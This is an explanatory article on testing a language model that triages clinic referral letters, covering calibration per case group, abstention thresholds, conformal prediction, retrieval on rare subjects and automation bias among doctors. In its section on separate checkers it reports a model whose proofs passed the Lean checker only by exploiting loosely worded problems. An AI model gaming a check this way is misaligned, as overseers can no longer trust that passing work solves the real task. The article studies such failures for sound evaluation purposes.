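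This kind of error is likely in rare cases, because the model may give the same common disease every time. Mode collapse makes the error more likely. In the earlier example, post-training and a low temperature together raised the probability of the answer "worn joint" from 70 to 97 per cent. If you asked that model ten times, all ten answers would be "worn joint" nearly three quarters of the time, although 30 per cent of such patients have a tumour.

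Asking different but related questions is a harder test than repeating the same one. Suppose a model puts the chance that a letter is urgent at 10 per cent. In separate conversations, it puts the chance of a tumour at 30 per cent, the chance that the letter is urgent if there is a tumour at 95 per cent, and the chance that it is urgent otherwise at 5 per cent. Those three answers imply a different figure:

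0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32

The model's answers contradict each other, so the clinic can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the diagnosis. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) checked seven current models this way. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted themselves least, by less than 2 percentage points on average. In all seven models, larger contradictions went with larger errors. Rewording the question did not always remove the contradictions, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were among the most persistent. However, the prompts contained all the evidence the models needed. A model that has never learned about a disease could leave it out of every answer and still be perfectly consistent.

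### A separate checker

The clinic could instead use another program to assess each answer, such as a second language model or a small statistical model trained on letters that doctors have already checked. A second language model may have no more information about a rare disease than the first, and may rate a wrong answer as correct for the same reason that the first model produced it.

A checker that applies fixed rules avoids that problem but can only check what someone has specified. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model attempt open problems in mathematics and checked its proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Two solutions that passed exploited the fact that the researchers had left out some conditions when wording the problems. These solutions were correct for the problems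 as written but didn't solve what mathematicians had meant to ask.

A simple rule-based checker could search referral letters for terms from a database of rare diseases and send any letter with a match to a doctor. It would miss letters in which the family doctor described the signs without naming a disease, and these may be the ones where help is most needed.

### Calibration error by case group

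A score is well calibrated if, among the answers with a score of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–10 per cent up to 90–100 per cent:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

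Suppose the clinic's model states 95 per cent for every letter. All the letters then fall into one bin, and the calibration error over the whole post is 2.1 points. The model even looks slightly cautious, because its overall accuracy is 97.1 per cent. The same calculation for each group gives a different picture:

| Letters | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
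| Common | 95% | 98% | −3 points |
| Uncommon | 95% | 85% | +10 points |
| Rare | 95% | 60% | +35 points |
| All | 95% | 97.1% | −2.1 points |

The model's confidence is too low on common letters and far too high on rare ones, and these errors partly cancel in the total. The clinic should therefore report the calibration error for each group it defined before the test.

Small groups make the calibration error look larger than it is. If 300 rare letters were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold 30, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 6 points by chance. Using fewer bins reduces this chance error. With very few letters, it is better to compare the group's average confidence with its accuracy.

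A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. Duan and colleagues tested 25 systems on nearly 11,000 questions, including decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. GPT-6 Luna was the most accurate, at 81 per cent, but had a calibration error of 12 points. Intern-Decision-2B, a small decision model, was right only 56 per cent of the time but had a calibration error of 2 points. The researchers' own decision model was 79 per cent accurate, with a calibration error of 1.5 points.

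Those averages do not show how well a model will do in a sparse domain. The decision models fell behind in medicine, finance and law, where the answer depended on specialist knowledge missing from the prompt. In separate experiments with known probabilities, they often picked the most likely outcome but substantially overstated its probability.

A model can also be well calibrated and still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and states 0 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero.

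### A useful ranking with the wrong numbers

Confidence scores can rank cases usefully even when their values are badly wrong. Khaitan and colleagues showed this with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and 100 mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. They asked the model to choose open problems that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, half little known and half moderately well known. It gave each one a probability of success and then worked on them for about three weeks, using web search, computation and several copies of itself in parallel.

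The researchers removed 13 problems that were badly stated in their list or already solved by the model or others. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10 per cent. Its forecasts had averaged 62 per cent, which would mean about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
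| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The researchers also computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one. Lower scores are better. The score was 0.351, whereas forecasting 50 per cent for every problem would have scored 0.25.

But if you pick one solved and one unsolved problem at random, the solved one has the higher forecast about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. (This measure, called AUROC, would be 50 per cent for random scores.) The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75 per cent, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the problems with the highest forecasts, even though the model did not solve most of them.

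Because there were only nine successes, the 71 per cent is very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. The set-up also encouraged overconfidence, because the model chose the problems by its own forecasts and so would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

A clinic with scores like these can recalibrate them by replacing each score with the share of answers at that level that were right. Here, a score of 50 to 69 per cent would become 5 per cent. Recalibration requires cases with known answers, and it corrects the scores without improving how they rank the answers. If the model gives a rare letter the same score as an easy one, the two will still have the same score after recalibration.

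### Error against coverage

To see what abstention can achieve, the clinic can sort its test letters by score and work out the error rate for every possible minimum score. Raising the minimum lowers coverage, and if the scores are any good it also lowers the error rate among the letters the model still answers. Here is an invented example for the 300 rare and 400 common letters in the planned sample:

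| Minimum score | Rare letters answered | Of these, wrong | Common letters answered | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 120 (40%) | 400 | 8 (2.0%) |
| 0.60 | 210 | 63 (30%) | 396 | 7 (1.8%) |
| 0.80 | 120 | 18 (15%) | 384 | 5 (1.3%) |
| 0.90 | 60 | 3 (5%) | 360 | 3 (0.8%) |

A graph of error against coverage can show a separate curve for each group. If a group's curve is flat, the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones in that group, however well it works on average.

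The clinic has to say which error rate its pass mark refers to. At a minimum score of 0.80, the model sends 15 per cent of the rare letters it answers to the wrong queue, which is 6 per cent of all rare letters. At a minimum of 0.90, the figures fall to 5 per cent and 1 per cent, and doctors would read 80 rare letters and 950 common ones a month.

Letting a model abstain can partly compensate for weak knowledge, as Moon's small models show. When they had to answer all 1,000 factual questions, they got 35 to 61 per cent right. On half of these questions, Moon recalibrated P(True) and let the models answer only when it was above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 50 per cent, they answered 46 per cent of the questions and got 71 per cent of those right. Raising the minimum to 90 per cent increased accuracy to 89 per cent, but the models then answered only 4 per cent of the questions.

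The best minimum depends on the costs. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −L and an unnecessary refusal −C. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the model should answer when:

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

If the penalty is 2 for a refusal and 20 for an error, the minimum confidence for answering is 86 per cent. If the penalty for an error is only 3, the minimum is 25 per cent. A single minimum for all letters will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

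Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which could not be answered properly because, for example, information was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62 per cent of the others, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. With extra reasoning turned on, the four models tested this way also solved more of the answerable questions but declined fewer of the rest. The scores depended mainly on language models' judgements, so the exact figures matter less than this pattern. A clinic that upgrades to a stronger model should test again how the model handles a letter with a missing page.

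### Set the threshold on one set and check it on another

The clinic should set the threshold on one set of letters and measure the error rate on another, as with the wording of the prompt. All letters about the same patient should go into the same set. If the clinic splits its 300 rare letters in half and the threshold lets through 30 of the second 150, two errors among those 30 would give an error rate of 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 21 per cent. To narrow that interval, the clinic may need to collect more rare letters for the second set.

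Both sets also have to resemble the letters the model will receive. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose questions Moon had spread evenly over ten levels of popularity. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the models answered 29 per cent of the PopQA questions but made so many errors that abstaining on every question would have scored better. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious. A clinic that set its threshold on common letters could find that the model answers too many rare ones incorrectly when it should abstain.

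A modest number of labelled cases can be enough for recalibration. Moon scored one model's decisions at the same threshold, giving 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average score was −0.89 with the raw P(True), −0.04 after recalibration on 100 labelled questions, +0.02 with 200 and only +0.04 with all 2,540. But these questions were of the same general kind, and a clinic would need labelled letters from each group that behaves differently.

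### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that turns any score into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. A letter whose set contains a single queue could go to the clerk, and a letter with several could go to a doctor. The steps are:

1. Take n letters for which doctors have chosen the right queue, and record the probability the model gave to that queue for each letter.
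2. Choose the share of misses the clinic will accept, called α. Sort the probabilities from highest to lowest and find the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
3. For a new letter, include every queue to which the model gives at least the cut-off probability.

With 999 letters and an allowed miss rate of 5 per cent, the cut-off is the 950th highest probability. If that is 3 per cent, and the model gives a new letter 90 per cent for orthopaedics, 8 per cent for the tumour clinic and 2 per cent for rheumatology, the set contains the first two.

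If the new letter comes from the same source as the other 999, the probability the model gives its right queue is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the letters are ranked together. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the first 950, in which case the set includes the right queue. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model will produce large sets and send most letters to doctors.

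However, the guarantee is an average over all letters. The sets could include the right queue for 96 per cent of common and uncommon letters and for none of the rare ones, and the average would still be 95 per cent. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate to 5 per cent among letters whose set contains a single queue. If 60 per cent of letters had one queue in their set and all the misses were among them, more than 8 per cent of those letters would go to the wrong queue.

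The clinic can get a guarantee for each group by computing a separate cut-off from that group's letters. For a 95 per cent guarantee, it needs at least 19 letters in the group, and for 99 per cent at least 99. With the minimum number, the cut-off is simply the lowest probability in the sample, so one odd letter can make every set very large. The result also depends on which letters happen to be in the sample:

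| Letters in the group | Position of the cut-off | Real coverage in an unlucky sample (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th | 85% or less |
| 100 | 96th | 91% or less |
| 300 | 286th | 93% or less |

Coverage in this table means the share of sets that include the right queue, not the share of letters the model answers.

The clinic also has to know a letter's group before it can use separate cut-offs. It can see which language a letter is in, but it doesn't know whether the patient has a rare condition, because that is what it is trying to find out. It can instead compute a cut-off for each queue from letters that really belonged there. The guarantee then holds for each queue, however rare. This needs at least 19 letters per queue, or 475 for 25 specialist queues, and some queues might take years to receive 19. A queue that the model often misses will also have a low cut-off, so it will appear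 in many sets and more letters will go to doctors.

### Why most tests reward guessing

A model may guess instead of abstaining because its developers trained and selected it on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, since any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. They examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

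Two OpenAI models show the effect on their set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5 mini on accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher, 21.8 per cent to 20.2.

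Their remedy is to announce a threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
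|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

With a penalty of 1, the answers in the table above would give GPT-5 mini an average of −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56. Both would have scored higher by always abstaining, but the ranking now reflects o4-mini's errors. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. The new part of the proposal is that developers should include penalties in the main tests they use to compare models and tell the models the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless.

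Kalai and colleagues admit that users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained ignores answers such as "I would guess". Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that people would soon leave a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30 per cent of their questions. That may be right for a consumer product, but at a clinic an abstention takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, which the clinic can weigh against the harm an error could do.

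### Whether models obey a stated threshold

The scoring rule rewards a model for judging well when to answer, but it cannot give the model that judgement. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, notes that the incentive does not ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether models follow such a rule.

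Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with announced thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90 per cent. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But at 75 and 90 per cent, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The two-answer check improved their scores at every threshold.

Wang and colleagues found that announcing penalties of 0.1 to 100 points had almost no effect. Their models kept answering nearly everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made no real difference. The two teams used different models, questions and prompts, so it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

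The wording of the prompt has a large effect on how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3, given a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80 per cent of questions at a threshold of 100 per cent.

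A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold. Moon told small models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", which raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 75 per cent. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Moon is an independent researcher working alone and did not test the largest commercial models, but the method is easy to copy. The clinic can give a model the same letters at several thresholds and check that it never answers a letter at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one.

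Training can make a model more cautious, but perhaps only for one level of risk. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained on logic puzzles with different penalties for errors each did best when the test penalty was close to the one used in training. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points with no test penalty and −2.36 with a test penalty of 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.56 with a test penalty of 20.

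It is safer to keep the threshold out of the prompt and have an ordinary program compare it with the model's score. Wang and colleagues did this using the confidence their models had stated. All ten models' average scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved, but they remained below what always abstaining would have scored, some slightly and others clearly. The program applies the same threshold to every letter, whereas a model's willingness to abstain can disappear after a harmless edit to the prompt. One model that Moon trained to abstain answered only 1 per cent of questions at a threshold of 75 per cent, but more than 90 per cent when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

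## How to decide whether and where to deploy

The clinic's model sent 40 of the month's 100 rare letters to the wrong queue. The clinic can try to improve the system, limit it to letters it handles well, have doctors review its suggestions, or leave it switched off. The right choice depends on how much the improvements help with rare letters, how well doctors sort those letters now, and whether anyone can spot a rare letter or a bad suggestion in time.

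### Letting the model look things up

Retrieval is often the easiest remedy to try because it leaves the model itself unchanged. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports on skin disease. It judges whether it has found enough to answer a question and, if not, rewrites the search and tries again. The researchers tested five language models with and without it on 437 questions from case reports published after the models' training ended:

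| Model | Right without retrieval | Right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 37.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 46.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 | 51.3% | 62.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 55.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 77.1% | 80.5% |

The weakest model gained most. For genetic and rare diseases, the largest gain by any of the five was 26 percentage points.

However, the table covers only 44 per cent of the 998 questions, those for which CORA classified the evidence it had found within three searches as sufficient. If retrieval made no difference to the rest, the overall gain would be about 10 points for Gemma 3 and 1.5 for GPT-5. The questions left out are probably more often about diseases with little literature.

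### Blind spots in the search

Search programs can also have trouble with rare subjects. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", but its network also learned from text in which some names appear far more often than others.

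Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured the effect on PopQA, the set of questions that Moon also used. They counted how often the answer appeared anywhere in the first ten passages:

| Search method | Rare subjects | Less common subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Embedding search (Contriever) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
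| Embedding search (NV-Embed) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| Contriever retrained on rare subjects | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |
| Retrained Contriever or keyword search, chosen per question | 79.1% | 78.7% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed did best on frequent subjects but was 35 points worse on rare ones, where plain keyword search beat it. For a question about where Pope John XIX was born, Contriever's first result was a page about John X of Antioch, a present-day patriarch. A search for one numbered type of a metabolic disease could likewise return a page about another type.

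Retraining the search program helped a lot, though it still did poorly on names with unusual spellings or characters. For the last row of the table, a small classifier sent each question to whichever method seemed more likely to work.

Better search also led to better answers. GPT-3.5, an old model, correctly answered 22.7 per cent of the questions about rare subjects from memory, 29.7 per cent with the original Contriever and 41.4 per cent with the retrained version. But keyword search reduced its accuracy on frequent subjects from 50.3 to 42.6 per cent, presumably because irrelevant passages caused errors on questions it could answer correctly from memory.

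In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for individual subjects that embedding search tends to miss. For each one, they ran searches based on related subjects and checked whether its page ranked in the first 50 of 800 candidates. The other 799 had no direct link to the search subject. Contriever succeeded only about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for random ranking.

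The researchers could partly predict these blind spots from the embeddings, before running any searches. The correlation between predicted and measured success was 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the search program. They then added short explanations from Wikipedia to documents that mentioned subjects at risk. This improved the ranking of relevant documents for all eight search programs, and it worked better than adding explanations for every subject. Adding explanations can't help with a disease that the reference source doesn't cover. Taghavi and colleagues didn't group subjects by rarity, so the evidence that rare subjects fare worse comes from Zhang and colleagues.

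The searches in both studies were for named subjects, but a referral letter may describe only the signs of a disease. The clinic should therefore test the search separately by running it on real letters and checking whether it finds the right page.

### Further training, tools and larger models

The results described earlier suggest how much the other remedies can help. Further training on text from the field, followed by a step to restore the ability to follow instructions, raised scores on hard tasks in two little-used programming languages from about 1 per cent to above 25 per cent. This training requires access to the model's weights and plenty of such text. Tools let GPT-5.4 solve every problem in Whitespace instead of none, but only because running the code showed whether it worked. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on Li's middle tiers of obscurity but hardly any better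 on the last.

The gains were measured on different tests, so they don't show which remedy is best. Further training can do damage. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Contriever on unsuitable examples, its success rate fell from 80.0 to 65.8 per cent on frequent subjects, though it rose from 52.3 to 62.9 per cent on rare ones.

A tool at the clinic could check a patient's age against a department's rules, but it couldn't confirm a diagnosis.

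After any remedy, the clinic should repeat the whole test on both rare and common letters, using only letters that nobody used to develop the remedy. An improvement of 20 points on rare letters prevents 20 errors a month, but a loss of one point on common letters adds 95. The remedy is still worthwhile if a rare error is 20 times as serious as a common one (20 × 20 = 400, against 95), but not if it is only four times as serious (4 × 20 = 80).

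### Comparing the model with current practice

Doctors also make mistakes on rare letters, so the clinic needs to know their error rate before it rejects a model for its mistakes. It can have doctors sort the test letters without seeing the model's answers, then compare their choices with the agreed correct queues. Doctors who helped decide the correct queues should not take part.

Imagine that doctors currently read every letter and send 2 per cent of common letters, 10 per cent of uncommon ones and 20 per cent of rare ones to the wrong queue. The model would save their time, but might make more errors. The clinic could let it sort a group alone if:

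(model's error rate − doctors' error rate) × cost of an error < cost of a doctor reading one letter

For the model's error rate, the clinic should use the upper end of the interval, which corresponds to the lower end for accuracy. In the planned sample of 1,000 letters, that was about 4 per cent for common letters, 19 per cent for uncommon ones and 46 per cent for rare ones. If reading a letter costs 0.1 units, so that ten readings cost as much as rebooking one appointment, the comparison is:

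| Letters | Doctors' error rate | Model's error rate, upper end | Cost of an error | Added harm per letter | Below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2% | 4% | 1 | 0.02 | yes |
| Uncommon | 10% | 19% | 1 | 0.09 | yes |
| Rare | 20% | 46% | 20 | 5.2 | no |

The uncommon letters barely pass, and they would fail if reading cost slightly less. The doctors' error rates are also estimates, so a more exact version would use an interval for the difference between the doctors' and the model's error rates on the same letters.

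A fixed pass mark can mislead if nobody checks it against current practice. The earlier example allowed at most 5 per cent of rare letters to go to the wrong queue. The doctors in this example would fail that test by a wide margin, so the clinic would be holding the model to a higher standard than its own doctors meet.

If the model passes for every group, the clinic can use it for all letters. If it passes for only some, the clinic can restrict it to those groups, provided staff can tell which group a letter belongs to. Where doctors will read the letter anyway, the clinic can still use the model to advise them, but it needs evidence that the advice improves their decisions. If an error would be serious, the clinic should not use the model for a group it can neither test nor reliably identify.

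### Sending rare letters to doctors

A program can easily recognise a letter that is written in a second language or comes from a children's hospital and pass it to a doctor, but spotting a rare condition is harder because that is itself a rare-case task.

Suppose a screening step flags 80 of the 100 rare letters for doctors to sort and misses 20, which go to the model. If the model gets 40 per cent of those 20 wrong, it makes 8 errors, compared with 40 if it sorted all 100. But the total is 8 only if the doctors make no mistakes. If they send 20 per cent of their 80 letters to the wrong queue, that adds 16 errors, for a total of 24.

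The step will also flag some ordinary letters. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would flag 495 of the 9,900 common and uncommon ones. Doctors would then read 575 letters a month, only one in seven of them rare. With reading at 0.1 units a letter, the monthly costs are:

| Arrangement | Letters doctors read | Errors on rare letters | Cost of all errors | Cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
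| Doctors sort everything | 10,000 | 20 | 630 | 1,000 | 1,630 |
| Model sorts everything | 0 | 40 | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Doctors sort flagged letters | 575 | 24 | 729 | 58 | 787 |

Sending flagged letters to doctors has the lowest total cost here, but patients with rare conditions do slightly worse than they do now. The clinic has to decide whether that is acceptable, because the total does not show who is harmed.

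The estimate of 8 remaining errors may also be too low. The letters that screening misses probably have few obvious signs of a rare condition, so the model may do worse on them than on the average rare letter. If it got all 20 missed letters wrong, there would be 36 errors on rare letters and the total cost would rise to 1,027, almost as much as using the model for everything. The clinic should therefore test the complete arrangement and measure the model's accuracy on the letters that screening misses.

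If the step flagged 240 of 300 rare letters in a test, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 84 per cent because of sampling error. With 25 missed letters and a model error rate of 46 per cent, 11 or 12 errors would remain instead of 8.

### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

Many organisations plan to make a model safe by having a person approve its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

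The doctors who received the errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. They named the right diagnosis in 76.1 per cent of cases, and the others did so in 90.5 per cent. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the doctors who received the errors were right in about 62 per cent of those, so they resisted many of the errors but far from all. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better on their own.

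Automation bias means accepting a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. A model that sorts 98 per cent of common letters correctly could build the same trust at the clinic before a rare letter arrives.

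Other studies report much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of observations. But that rate includes cases in which the AI was right, so it will be low for a model that is rarely wrong, even if doctors accept every wrong suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists changed a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7 per cent, and a wrong one to a right one in only 29.

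The most useful figures for the clinic separate good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, then see CORA's answer and its sources and decide whether to change their minds. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Doctors who were wrong adopted CORA's right answer in 64.3 per cent of cases. Doctors who were right kept their answer against CORA's wrong one in 64.6 per cent, which means they lost it in 35.4 per cent. The effect of advice on the number of right decisions is then:

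change = 0.643 × (cases only the model gets right) − 0.354 × (cases only the doctor gets right)

If these rates apply at the clinic, and the doctors and the model make their errors independently, the model's advice would reduce the doctors' errors on common letters but increase them on rare ones. Of 100 rare letters, the model would be right and the doctor wrong on 12, and the reverse would be true on 32. The advice would correct about 8 of the doctors' errors and cause about 11 new ones, raising the total from 20 to nearly 24. On 9,500 common letters, where the doctors and the model are each wrong 2 per cent of the time, the same calculation reduces the doctors' errors from 190 to about 136.

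Adding a doctor to a stronger model doesn't guarantee a better result either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI did alone.

### What makes review work better

Citations can increase trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and misleading sources may have been more common on harder questions. Still, if a clinic adds retrieval to reduce errors, its doctors may catch fewer of the errors that remain.

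It may help to have the doctor decide first. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged whether two faces matched and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They kept their correct decisions 84 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong, but they also kept 41 per cent of their wrong decisions when the advice was right. Overall performance did not differ significantly between ways of showing the advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still gave up many correct answers, so deciding first isn't enough on its own.

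Warnings about individual cases are more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial, gave 72 doctors ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light, like any check by a second language model, would also be least useful for a disease that all three models know little about.

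Experience offers some protection. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts followed wrong AI advice less often. Stated distrust is a weaker safeguard. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but they made larger errors.

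The clinic can test its reviewers by occasionally adding an old letter with a deliberately wrong suggestion and counting how often they catch the error. Half of these letters should concern rare conditions. Staff should know about the tests in advance, and the test letters must never lead to a real appointment.

### Monitoring after deployment

A random audit would find very few of the rare letters that the screening step misses. Each month, about 20 of these letters are among the 9,425 that the step doesn't flag, so a random sample of 300 unflagged letters would contain fewer than one of them on average.

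The clinic can improve its odds of finding errors by auditing more of the letters that came close to being flagged. If it reads one in five of those and one in a hundred of the rest, it should count each error from the first group as 5 and each from the second as 100 when it estimates the total. Every few months, it should also list the patients who turned out to have a rare condition and check where the system sent their letters. This will find many more errors, but only after a delay, and it will miss patients whose condition nobody has diagnosed.

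The clinic should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the model. If it expects 8 errors a month on unflagged rare letters, chance variation alone would produce 16 or more in fewer than one month in a hundred, so 16 would be a reasonable trigger. If the true rate doubled, the count would have about a 53 per cent chance of reaching 16 in any given month, and about a 90 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three months. A single dangerous error should lead to an immediate investigation, whatever the monthly count.

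The clinic can detect some changes before any patient has a diagnosis. It can submit a fixed set of old letters every week. If the answers change, or if the system suddenly flags a smaller share of incoming letters, the supplier may have changed the model. A new group of patients or a new form used by family doctors is also a reason to test again, even if the model is the same.

After every model update, the clinic should repeat the test for each group and look at the letters that the old version sorted correctly but the new one doesn't. A higher overall score isn't enough, because Lei and colleagues found that a stronger model can be worse at abstaining. The contract should let the clinic keep the old version until it finishes testing. The clinic also needs enough doctors to take over the letters if it withdraws the model, or staff will be under pressure to ignore the trigger.

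### When outputs become training data

A model's mistakes can also make later models worse. If the clinic records the model's choice of queue as a doctor's, and a developer later trains on those records, the next model will learn that some rare letters belong in common queues. Suppose each model recognises 60 per cent of the rare letters that are correctly labelled in its training data, and only its labels go into the next model's data. Of 100 rare letters, 60 would still have the right label after one round, 36 after two and 22 after three.

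Rare cases can disappear even without labelling errors. If a model writes 1,000 artificial letters to train its successor, and a certain disease should appear in one letter in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will mention it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A successor trained only on that set would have no examples of the disease and would be unlikely to write any for the next model. Researchers call this gradual loss of variety model collapse.

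Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, explain it using a bell curve in place of a language model. In each round, a program draws numbers from the curve and fits a new curve to them. If it keeps only the latest numbers, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. If it keeps the original data and every later round as well, the shrinkage stops. An earlier result that they cite gives the expected share of the original variance (the square of the spread) that remains in the long run:

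share remaining = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

n is the number of items in each round. The share is about 84 per cent with 10 items and 99 per cent with 200, so keeping the real data prevents most of the loss.

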